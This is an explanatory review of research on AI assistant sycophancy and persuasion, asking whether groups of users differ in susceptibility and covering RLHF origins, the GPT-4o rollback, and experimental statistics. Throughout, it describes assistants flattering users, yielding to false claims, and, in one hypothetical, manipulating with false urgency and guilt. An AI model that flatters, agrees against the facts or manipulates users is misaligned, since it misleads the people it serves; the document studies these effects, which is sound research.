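# Differences between groups of users in susceptibility to sycophancy and persuasion from AI assistants

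## Sycophancy, persuasion and why groups of users might differ

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers people in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. People ask assistants for facts and for advice about money, quarrels, work and politics, and the replies can change what they believe and do. Researchers study two such influences, sycophancy and persuasion. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, affirm or praise the user beyond what the facts or the user's conduct warrant. Persuasion is any change in a person's belief or behaviour caused by communication, whether by sound argument or not. Experiments have shown that both affect users on average. Researchers know much less about whether these effects differ by country, language, age, gender, education, attitude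 to AI or mental health.

### What counts as sycophancy

The term "sycophancy" came into AI research as a comparison with people. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which develops a questionnaire on the subject, cites Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants as people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defined sycophancy as replies that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, and much later work starts from that definition. The comparison with people is imperfect. As Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding*, a human flatterer has something to gain, whereas an assistant's agreement is a by-product of its training and design.

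Sycophancy is easiest to check when the assistant gives in on a fact. For example, a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, the assistant answers 1989, the user objects that it was surely 1991, and the assistant apologises and agrees.

Sycophancy is harder to detect when the assistant affirms the user's conduct, because no fact settles whether the user acted well. For example, a user writes that he read his sister's diary because he was worried about her, and the assistant replies that any caring brother would have done the same. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, call this social sycophancy. They note that it can occur even when the assistant openly disagrees with the user. If a user fears she has done wrong and the assistant assures her that she has not, the reply contradicts what she said but still tells her what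 she hoped to hear.

Assistants can also praise users too much, for example by calling a weak first poem the work of a rare talent. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes this from agreement, which concerns whether the assistant adopts the user's position, while praise concerns how highly it rates the position or the person. An assistant can call an essay brilliant and still reject its thesis. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also treats agreement and praise as separate model behaviours rather than as signs of a single underlying tendency. A group of users that especially likes praise may therefore be no more likely than others to accept a false date from an assistant.

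Agreement is not sycophantic when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only agreement with claims that call for correction, qualification or resistance. Experiments with human participants often use a looser definition. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning, whether or not it is deserved. This is sensible when people bring their own family troubles and nobody can say who was right, but some of the affirmation in such a study may have been fair.

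### Persuasion and manipulation

Suppose a user opposes a new tram line in her town. The assistant persuades her if it sets out what similar lines cost per passenger and how accident figures changed in comparable towns, and she ends up mildly in favour. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning. The assistant would be manipulating her if it created urgency by falsely telling her that the consultation closes tonight, and induced guilt by adding that the next child hit by a car will be on her conscience if she stays silent.

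*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation in much this way, as a harmful subset of persuasion, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, in which people change their minds only if the evidence survives their own scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction and acknowledges that it is hard to apply. One reason is that people can miss false claims in a conversation that looks like honest argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued about British policy with thousands of participants. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much change of mind as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong.

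Sycophancy usually makes users more confident in views they already hold, while persuasion usually moves them to new ones. The definitions overlap, since making someone more confident also changes a belief, but the direction of the change matters when comparing groups. Someone with fixed opinions may reject every argument against them and treat any agreement as proof. Someone with no view on a tax reform has nothing for a sycophantic assistant to confirm, but a persuasive one has ample opportunity to influence them. Someone who distrusts machines may discount both agreement and arguments from an assistant. Researchers therefore can't infer that a group is susceptible to sycophancy because it is easy to persuade, and have to test the two separately.

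### Why training on human approval produces agreement

Developers usually build an assistant in two stages. They first train a base model to continue text, then train it to answer people. Much of this second stage, called post-training, relies on human approval. Raters compare replies to the same request and pick the best. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the developer adjusts the assistant towards replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters pick the agreeing reply more often than its merits justify, the reward model learns to score agreement highly and the adjusted assistant agrees more often. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views.

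Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Take a question on which the user has signalled a false belief, and let *p* be the probability that the model endorses it before this training. When the training pressure β is light, their result comes down to:

change in *p* ≈ β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

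The sign of the bracketed term determines the direction of the change, and the factor *p*(1 − *p*) scales its size. With β at 1 and a reward gap of 0.25, a model that agreed 20% of the time moves to about 24%, while one that agreed 1% of the time hardly moves. To measure how often the bracketed term is positive, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. For the others, optimisation pushed towards correction, so approval training does not teach agreement on every question. The bias favours whatever stance the user has signalled, so it can affect users on either side of a political issue.

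More recent evidence weakens the simplest explanation, that raters just like being agreed with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three large collections of human comparisons. In the collection where raters most favored agreeable replies, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps were often largest where the user was right. The smallest gap, 1.5 points, came from a collection that sampled raters in five countries. This difference may not be cultural, because the collections also differ in their requests, their instructions and the number of replies offered.

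Preference training may not be the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained version. That places the behaviour in post-training, which also includes supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example replies rather than from comparisons between replies.

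In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had made the model validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The company had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

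### How an experiment measures the effect

Comparing people who have talked to a sycophantic assistant with people who have not would reveal little about the assistant's effect, because the two groups may have differed beforehand. For example, people who turn to a chatbot after a quarrel may already have been surer of themselves. A randomised experiment assigns conversations by chance. With enough participants, the groups are then similar in everything but the conversation, and the difference in their later answers is the treatment effect, averaged over all participants.

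The measured effect depends on the comparison condition, meaning what the other participants received. Hackenburg and colleagues had their comparison group chat with an AI about a non-political topic, so that talking to an AI could not by itself explain the result. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that presented several perspectives, and in some of their studies added a third that questioned the user's views. If they had compared the sycophantic assistant only with the one that questioned users, the result would have mixed the effect of affirmation with the effect of contradiction. Effects measured in different countries are comparable only if the studies used matching comparison conditions.

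Researchers report effects in different units. Suppose 200 people who have fallen out with a friend discuss it with an assistant, half with a neutral version and half with a sycophantic one, and then say whether they will apologise. If 50 of the 100 people in the neutral group say yes and 40 of the 100 in the sycophantic group do, the effect is −10 percentage points (40% minus 50%). The odds of apologising are the number who will divided by the number who won't, which is 50/50 = 1 in the neutral group and 40/60 = 0.67 in the sycophantic group. The odds ratio is therefore 0.67, where 1 would mean no effect. If the participants had instead rated their willingness from 1 to 7, with averages of 4.5 and 4.2, researchers would divide the difference of −0.3 by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around the average. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect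 is −0.2 standard deviations, which researchers write as *d* = −0.2 (some drop the sign).

Persuasion studies often measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and report each step as a percentage point. A ten-point effect means the average rating moved by ten points, not that one person in ten changed sides.

The choice of unit can create or hide a difference between groups. If 90% of a second group would apologise after the neutral conversation, the same odds ratio of 0.67 would reduce that to about 86%, a drop of 4 points compared with 10 in the first group. The effect is the same in both groups when expressed as an odds ratio, but more than twice as large in the first group when expressed in percentage points.

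### From the average to the group

Studies from 2026 have established average effects for both influences. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic assistant ended up less satisfied with their real-life social contacts than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, *d* = 0.20). In the *Science* version of their study, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people were less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict after a single sycophantic conversation.

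Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. AI systems moved political attitudes 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including world champions. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had trained against it. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

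An average shift of six points can describe very different populations. Everyone may have moved by six points, or half by twelve and half not at all, or half by eighteen while the rest moved six points the other way. Breaking results down by group shows who is easier to persuade only if it compares how far each group moved. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 characteristics of their participants and found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). But a group that was five points easier for both humans and AI to move would show no difference in this lead.

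Groups of users may differ partly because assistants reply to them differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models messages that varied in how receptive the user seemed to disagreement. The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the least receptive messages and 14.0% of the most receptive. Putting a short profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate by about 7 percentage points on average. The users were synthetic, so these figures do not describe everyday use. But if real groups differ in how firmly they state their views, or in how much an assistant has stored about them, the same product will be more sycophantic to some groups than to others.

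Groups might also differ because of traits of the users themselves. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 participants try three styles of assistant and choose one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one and the rest chose one of the other two. An MIT project described in LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* is testing whether people with little confidence or expertise benefit from relying on a sycophantic assistant, while people who already rely on AI too much are harmed by it. The project has no results yet. Du and colleagues propose, but have not tested, that collectivist cultural settings, where ties to the group come first, encourage sycophancy as a sign of loyalty, and that people in individualist settings are more sensitive to whether it is authentic.

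The question of who is more affected splits into three. Do assistants give some groups more sycophantic or more persuasive replies than others? Do some groups respond more strongly to the same replies? And can psychologists' findings about cultures predict the answer to either question?

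## Defining "more susceptible" and sizing the test

One group of users is more susceptible to sycophancy than another if the same sycophantic reply affects its members more. Assistants may still flatter the less susceptible group more often, and that group may be more affected overall because its members use assistants more.

### Exposure, effect and burden

Suppose the members of group A have 10 advice chats a week with an assistant, and 40% of those chats are sycophantic. Each sycophantic chat makes a user surer of being in the right by 1 unit on some scale. The members of group B have 3 advice chats a week, 50% of them sycophantic, and each sycophantic chat makes them surer by 1.5 units. Multiplying the three numbers gives the group's weekly total, or burden:

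burden = chats × share that are sycophantic × effect of each sycophantic chat

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice chats a week | 10 | 3 |
| Share that are sycophantic | 40% | 50% |
| Sycophantic chats a week (exposure) | 4 | 1.5 |
| Effect of each sycophantic chat | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weekly burden | 4 | 2.25 |

Group B is more susceptible because the same chat moves its members 50% further, but Group A has the larger burden because its members have more than twice as many sycophantic chats. If a developer halved the share of chats that are sycophantic for everyone, the weekly burden would fall by 2 units for A's members and about 1.1 for B's. But if B's members started to use assistants as much as A's do, their burden would rise to 7.5, so anyone who expects use to spread has more reason to worry about B.

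The multiplication assumes that effects add up, so that the tenth sycophantic chat does as much as the first. This may not hold. Users who are already certain they are right can't become much surer, so multiplying could overestimate the total effect on heavy users. Effects may also fade between chats, as they did over several months in the debate experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. Sycophancy may also lead people to use the assistant more. In the live-chat study by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real past conflict with an assistant over eight rounds. Those who got the sycophantic version rated their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher on a 7-point scale. If people act on such intentions, a group with a larger effect per chat will eventually have more chats too.

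An experiment that gives everyone one conversation measures the effect of that conversation but not differences in exposure, which matter for persuasion as well. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, paid 14,779 British adults to take part in experiments in which AI models tried to talk people into signing real petitions. In the second experiment, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers caution that people may be hard to engage like this outside a paid survey, and suggest that exposure may limit such persuasion more than rhetoric does. If so, groups may differ more in how willing they are to talk to a persuasive AI than in how far it moves them, and an experiment that pays everyone to talk can't detect differences in willingness.

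A claim about susceptibility also has to specify the outcome. In exploratory analyses of the petition experiments, the AI changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. Which group appears more susceptible therefore depends on whether a researcher measures attitudes or signatures.

### The interaction, and what does not test it

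Once the outcome is fixed and exposure is equal, a difference in susceptibility is an interaction, which is a difference between two differences:

interaction = (treated − control in group A) − (treated − control in group B)

Suppose that after a neutral conversation, group A rates its willingness to apologise at 4.5 on average and group B at 5.5. After a sycophantic conversation, the averages are 4.0 and 5.0. Group A is less willing to apologise in both conditions, but both averages fell by 0.5, so the interaction is zero and neither group is more susceptible. If group B's average had fallen only to 5.3, the interaction would be −0.5 − (−0.2) = −0.3, and group A would be more susceptible.

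Researchers usually estimate this with a regression:

outcome = *a* + *b* × treated + *c* × group + *d* × (treated × group)

Here "treated" is 1 for people who had the conversation being tested and 0 for the rest, and "group" is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The coefficient *b* is the treatment effect in group B, *c* is the gap between the groups when neither is treated, and *d* is the interaction. *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials leveraging external data* (2025) describes testing *d* as consistent with standard practice in trials.

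Many articles report instead that their results held when controlling for demographics, which means the researchers included the term *c* × group but left out *d*. This model estimates a single effect for everyone, so it can't show whether the effect differs between groups. A stable estimate isn't evidence that the groups respond alike, because randomisation has already balanced demographics across the conditions, so controlling for them barely changes the estimate. If a conversation moved women by 10 points and men not at all, a study with equal numbers of each would find an average effect of 5 points whether or not it controlled for gender.

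In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues report that their results were robust to controlling for age, gender, education and income. This does not address whether people were easier to persuade depending on any of these characteristics. They did estimate an interaction with prior support, which let them compare supporters with others.

Cheng and colleagues report in the summary of their *Science* article that the effects persisted when they controlled for individual traits. That alone doesn't test whether the effects differ between people with different traits, but the researchers also tested the interactions. In their live-chat study, each extra point on a scale of attitude to AI was associated with a 0.43-point stronger wish to use the assistant again. However, the interaction between attitude and sycophancy for this outcome is not among those they list as having a *p*-value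 below 0.05. The study therefore gives no good evidence that sycophancy increased this wish more in people who liked AI than in others.

Another common mistake is to test each group separately and conclude that only one is susceptible because only its effect is statistically significant. Suppose the effect is 0.25 in group A and 0.10 in group B, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.10. An estimate is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the effect in group A is significant, at 2.5 standard errors, and the effect in group B is not, at 1. But the difference between the groups is 0.15, with a standard error of 0.14, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that large.

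### The answer can depend on the scale

The choice of unit can change which group counts as more susceptible, and a larger sample can't solve that problem. Suppose 10% of group A would break off a friendship after a neutral conversation and 20% after a sycophantic one, while in group B the figures are 50% and 62%. The increase is larger in group B when measured in percentage points (12 versus 10), but larger in group A when measured as a ratio (2 versus 1.24).

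| | Neutral | Sycophantic | Change in percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 20% | +10 | 2.25 |
| Group B | 50% | 62% | +12 | 1.63 |

Group B is more susceptible when the effect is measured in percentage points, but group A is more susceptible when it is measured as an odds ratio. One way to understand how both can be correct is to imagine that people end the friendship once their inclination to do so passes a threshold. Many people in group B are close to the threshold, so a small push moves many of them past it. Few people in group A are that close, so it takes a stronger push to move even 10% of them. The odds ratio is closer to a measure of the push, while percentage points measure the share of people who change their decision. Someone estimating how many friendships an assistant will end needs percentage points, but a psychologist who wants to know whose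 judgement flattery distorts most may prefer odds ratios. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the data, and reporting all four percentages lets readers calculate the other one.

If the percentage rises in one group and stays the same or falls in the other, the groups differ whether the change is measured in percentage points or in odds. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) lists tests for such differences, called qualitative interactions, and tests for differences larger than a threshold set in advance.

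Rating scales have a milder version of the problem. A group that already averages 6.3 out of 7 on being in the right can rise by at most 0.7, however strongly flattery affects it. Cheng and colleagues refitted their main analyses with a model that does not treat the steps of the rating scale as equal, and the petition researchers refitted theirs with a logistic model, which works in odds. Both found that their conclusions about average effects held up. An interaction is more sensitive to the scale, so it needs its own check. The petition researchers checked the interaction with prior support and found that ceilings in the measures did not explain the contrast between supporters and others.

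### How many people an interaction needs

Suppose an experiment has *N* participants, drawn equally from two groups, with half of each group in each condition, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. The average of *n* people's answers has a variance (the squared standard error) of 1/*n*. The variance of a sum or difference of independent averages is the sum of their variances.

The average effect compares two averages of *N*/2 people each:

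standard error = √(2/*N* + 2/*N*) = 2/√*N*

The interaction combines four averages of *N*/4 people each:

standard error = √(4/*N* + 4/*N* + 4/*N* + 4/*N*) = 4/√*N*

So the interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect in the same study. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For that, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84 to raise the chance of reaching it to 80%. Detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations therefore takes (2.8 × 2 / 0.2)² = 784 people. Detecting an interaction half as large, 0.1, takes (2.8 × 4 / 0.1)² = 12,544.

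That is 16 times as many, a ratio that the statistician Andrew Gelman made well known in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). One factor of 4 comes from the doubled standard error and the other from the halved effect. The doubling is arithmetic, but the halving is an assumption, which Gelman defends only as a useful starting point. Some readers of the post saw no reason to expect it, and one thought that half was already generous. The sample needed depends heavily on it, as these cases with the same average effect of 0.2 show:

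| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Interaction | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 12,544 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3,136 |
| 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 784 |
| 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 349 |

A journal guide for psychologists, *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, sorts interactions similarly, by whether the second group shows a weaker effect, no effect or a reversed one, and recommends a sample size for each of 12 types. For sycophancy, the first two rows of the table seem the most plausible, because flattery probably has some effect on both groups.

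What can a study of 800 people detect, then? With 80% power, only an interaction of about 0.4 standard deviations (2.8 × 4 / √800). The live-chat study by Cheng and colleagues had exactly 800 participants, and its published standard errors match the theory closely. For the wish to use the assistant again, the standard error was 0.141 points for the average effect and 0.273 for the interaction with gender, almost double. These figures imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the smallest interaction the study could reliably detect was about 0.8 points. The average effect itself was 0.6. (The preprint gives 800 participants as the target for detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. By the formula above, 800 people are enough for an average effect of 0.2, and 0.1 would take 3,136.)

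Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. For gender, the data support the more modest claim that neither men nor women are immune. If sycophancy had raised the wish to return only among women, or only among men, the interaction between sycophancy and gender would have exceeded 1 point, and the study would almost certainly have detected it. But the 95% confidence interval for that interaction extends about half a point either side of the estimate, so a study of this size can still miss a gender difference nearly as large as the average effect.

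Low power also distorts significant results. If a study has 80% power for its average effect, its power for an interaction half as large is about 10%. Only unusually large estimates can then reach significance, and in Gelman's simulation, such estimates overstated the true interaction more than threefold on average. In a study of 784 people, a true interaction of 0.1 would typically be published as about 0.34. A large difference between young and old users in a small experiment is therefore likely to be much smaller in a repeat, if it appears at all.

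All this assumes groups of equal size. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, shows that in general the variance of the interaction is the sum of the variances of the four averages. The smallest of the four groups dominates that sum. If only 10% of participants belong to the group of interest, detecting an interaction of 0.1 takes about 34,800 people instead of 12,544. Recruiting more of the majority hardly helps. In a study of 1,000 people with 100 from a minority, adding 10,000 people from the majority would only reduce the standard error from 0.21 to 0.20. Recruiting extra people from the minority is far cheaper.

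Researchers can reduce the sample they need by asking for people's views before the conversation as well as after it and adjusting for the earlier answer, as the petition researchers did. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, this cuts the unexplained variance to 36% of what it was, and the sample needed falls in proportion, from 12,544 to about 4,500. Some persuasion experiments are also already large. The second petition experiment had nearly 8,000 people in persuasive conversations and about 2,000 in the comparison group. If its participants were split evenly into two groups of users, it could reliably detect a gap between them of about 7 percentage points in the effect on signing, roughly a third of the average effect.

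### Testing many groups at once

Survey platforms make it easy to record age, gender, income, personality and a dozen other traits, but testing more traits raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. With a significance threshold of 0.05, each test of a trait that makes no difference has a 5% chance of a false positive. Across 20 such tests, if they are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

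Cheng and colleagues list 12 interactions with *p*-values below 0.05 in their preprint, which covers the live-chat study and a hypothetical one in which 804 people read a dilemma and imagined themselves as the user. Judging from the corrected values in the same list, they ran 22 tests for each outcome in the hypothetical study and 21 in the live one. With six outcomes per study, that makes 258 tests, of which about 13 would fall below 0.05 by chance alone.

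The researchers dealt with this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among accepted results. In the usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, one sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 2 × 0.05/*m*, and so on. One then accepts the last result that falls below its limit and all those ranked before it. One of the 12 interactions remained significant after this correction. In the hypothetical study, sycophancy raised people's sense of being right more if they had a positive attitude to AI.

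In another comparison, sycophancy appeared to cut nonbinary participants' willingness to repair a conflict by 2.6 points more than women's, a huge difference on a 7-point scale. The *p*-value was 0.0023, just above the limit for the smallest of 22. But the sample had only 10 nonbinary participants. Correcting for the number of tests can't make a comparison based on ten people reliable, so the result would have deserved no more trust if it had fallen just below the limit.

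Correcting for the number of tests reduces power, and *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* notes that researchers who test several characteristics one at a time are then particularly likely to miss real differences. If the interaction of 0.1 had to meet the threshold for the smallest of 22 *p*-values, the required sample would rise from 12,544 to about 24,000.

Preregistration addresses the same problem before data collection. Researchers publish which groups they will compare, on which outcome and scale, and where they will draw the line between, say, younger and older users. Without such a plan, readers can't tell how many analyses the researchers tried, and five possible age limits and six outcomes already allow 30. Preregistration helps here only if the plan covers the group comparisons. Cheng and colleagues preregistered regressions concerning sycophancy and features of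 the reply such as its style, and they present their tests of user traits as robustness checks. Gelman warns against preregistering the main effect and then looking around in the interactions. In a 2023 follow-up with the same title, he cites a claimed link between men's arm size and their political attitudes that appeared only after the researchers took the parents' social status into account.

A different approach is to estimate all the groups together. A hierarchical model assumes that the true effects in, say, 20 countries scatter around a common average, and estimates the scatter along with the effects. It then pulls each country's estimate towards the average, more strongly where the country's own data are noisy. The weight on a country's own estimate is

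weight = (scatter of true effects)² / [(scatter of true effects)² + (standard error)²]

If the average effect is 0.2, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, and one country's measured effect is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, the weight on that country's own result is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The model's estimate for that country is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26. This works well against exaggerated findings from small samples, but if a country really is exceptional and its sample is small, the model will pull its estimate close to the average.

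Causal forests suit a researcher who doesn't know in advance which traits matter. This machine-learning method builds many decision trees, each of which splits participants by traits such as age or education where treatment effects differ most between the resulting groups. Typically, one part of the data is used to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects, so that chance differences that influenced the splits don't bias the estimates. Averaging over the trees gives a predicted effect for each combination of traits. A forest can reveal combinations that nobody would have thought to test, such as older people who use AI daily. But it still needs the sample sizes given above, and any pattern it finds is best treated as a hypothesis for a new study. Some related methods lack a valid significance test, and *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials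 leveraging external data* excludes several from its comparison for that reason.

### When the samples differ in more than the group

Because participants are randomly assigned to an assistant, the treatment effect within each group is trustworthy. But nationality and age are not randomly assigned, so a difference between the groups' effects may come from anything else that distinguishes the two samples.

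Suppose that in each of two countries, a sycophantic conversation has an effect of 0.3 on people without a degree and 0.1 on graduates. Graduates make up 20% of the participants in the first country and 80% in the second, where the researchers used an English-language online platform. The measured effects are 0.26 in the first country and 0.14 in the second. With enough participants, the interaction of 0.12 between country and treatment will be highly significant, even though people with the same education respond identically in both countries.

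Fixing this requires a treatment × education term in the regression alongside the treatment × country term. Adding education only as an ordinary control variable removes differences in average answers but not differences in treatment effects, which is also why controlling for demographics does not test susceptibility. Researchers need the term if they want to find out whether culture makes people more susceptible, because differences in education could otherwise distort the comparison. But if a government wants to know how strongly its population would respond, education is part of the answer, and instead of the term the researchers need a sample with the same share of graduates as the population.

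The published experiments show how many such differences can arise. Cheng and colleagues and the petition researchers both recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Cheng and colleagues recruited in the United States and Hackenburg and colleagues in the United Kingdom, and both required fluent English. That restriction is mild in these two countries, but in India or Nigeria it would probably select people with far more schooling than average. Translating the study instead would change the assistant's replies, so exposure might no longer be equal.

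Participants in the petition study earned about £12 an hour. In a country where £12 is a day's wage, the same rate may attract different people and make them more eager to please the researchers, but a lower rate would also change who signs up. Experience with AI is another confound, because a sample from a country where few people use assistants may consist of enthusiasts, or of people who have never had a long conversation with one.

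Entry requirements can also select differently from one group to another. Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people for their live-chat study and screened out 881. They kept only people who recalled a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling off the guest list for a party. In a country where such conflicts are rarer, or where people are less ready to admit to them, the same filter would keep a smaller and perhaps more unusual part of the population.

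Researchers can reduce these problems by recruiting through similar channels everywhere, setting quotas for age and education, matching pay to local wages, and recording how often people use AI. They must also check that the questionnaire means the same thing to each group. Pooling a trial with outside data is risky when the two follow different patterns. *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials leveraging external data* simulated this by supplementing trials with 1,000 mismatched outside cases. Simply merging the two sets produced too many false interactions. Two methods designed to handle such mismatches kept false interactions at the intended rate and raised the power to detect a real one by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

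## Choosing measures that mean the same in every group

Researchers can't directly observe how much an assistant has influenced someone. They infer it from answers to questions or from actions such as signing a petition, but two equally affected groups may answer or act differently. A measure for comparing groups must therefore capture the right outcome and give equal scores to equal changes in every group.

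### What the common outcomes capture

Persuasion experiments often ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. A comparison group must also give both ratings, because ratings can change without any persuasion. Someone who answers 95 the first time will often give a lower number the second time by chance. Researchers must also record whether people moved towards or away from their own earlier view. If average support for a ban on single-use plastics falls by ten points, the assistant may have made supporters less supportive or opponents more opposed, and sycophancy would normally do only the second.

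Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people in the United States discuss three policy proposals with one of four versions of an assistant. One version was instructed to put accuracy first, one to be more sycophantic, and one to be less sycophantic, while the fourth was unmodified. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, and this share did not differ significantly between versions. However, users of the accuracy-first version moved further towards disagreeing with the proposals than users of the unmodified one. This doesn't show whether they moved away from their own earlier views.

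Sycophancy can make people more confident in an opinion without changing it, so many studies also measure confidence. In the same experiment, average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a 5-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. But an average can miss a minority whom the assistant made less confident. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the unmodified one, although the p-value for this difference rose to 0.056 after correction for the number of outcomes.

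*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) measured confidence in more detail. Twenty-four students tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot and one with a less sycophantic chatbot. Before and after each attempt, they rated 12 statements about the program on a slider from −100 (certain it is false) to 100 (certain it is true). The students' confidence became better aligned with the truth when they used the less sycophantic chatbot, but this alignment did not improve significantly with the sycophantic one. They judged about the same number of statements correctly with both chatbots, so a true-or-false quiz would not have detected the effect.

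Quarrels have no answer key, so Cheng and colleagues asked participants how right or wrong their own behaviour had been. They also measured willingness to repair the conflict with three statements, about apologising, making things better and changing something about oneself. In the live-chat study, sycophancy raised the sense of being right by 1.03 points on a 7-point scale and lowered willingness to repair by 0.49. These outcomes don't have to change together. In a community where people apologise out of courtesy, without admitting guilt, a sycophantic assistant could distort people's judgement of the quarrel without changing their willingness to apologise. The group would then be susceptible on the first measure and resistant on the second.

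Trust, satisfaction and the wish to return measure how much people like an assistant, which is a poor guide to how much it has changed their opinions. Naveed and Fain's participants gave the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47, even though the versions changed opinions about equally often. The wish to return still helps predict people's exposure to an assistant. A choice between assistants is better evidence of preference than a rating, but it depends on the alternatives. In their choice experiment, for example, Ibrahim and colleagues offered only the sycophantic assistant and the two other styles they had built.

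Ratings like these also tend to cluster near the top of the scale. The unmodified assistant in Naveed and Fain's experiment scored 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for a sycophantic version to score higher, and none did. Naveed and Fain suggest that the unmodified assistant was already quite sycophantic, but the ceiling on the scale may also have contributed. Researchers can guard against this by piloting their questions in each group and keeping those that people answer near the middle of the scale after a neutral conversation.

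### Scoring how sycophantic an assistant seems

The Social Sycophancy Scale is a questionnaire for rating a chatbot's behaviour when there is no factual answer to compare it with. Rehani and colleagues at the University of Toronto wrote 30 statements based on dictionary definitions and earlier research. They tested these statements, and later selections from them, on three samples of 291, 291 and 295 people. Each participant read a conversation between a chatbot and somebody else and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on every statement.

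Eight statements remained, grouped into three facets. The table shows the second sample's average ratings of two chatbots, one instructed to agree and flatter and one instructed to challenge the user.

| Facet | Statements about the chatbot | Sycophantic bot | Challenging bot | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | supported the user's view; disagreed (reversed); questioned assumptions (reversed) | 4.46 | 2.70 | 2.17 |
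| Obsequiousness | flattered too much; seemed eager to please; tried to win favour | 3.82 | 2.17 | 1.85 |
| Excitement | was enthusiastic; seemed excited to engage | 3.93 | 3.51 | 0.46 |
| All eight | | 4.09 | 2.70 | 2.32 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 2.32 means that the average rating of the sycophantic bot is higher than about 99% of the ratings of the other bot. In the third sample, which read different conversations, *d* was 1.57. Both figures show that outside readers can easily tell apart two bots built to be opposites. They do not measure how much either bot influenced anybody, so they are not comparable with the effects of sycophancy on users.

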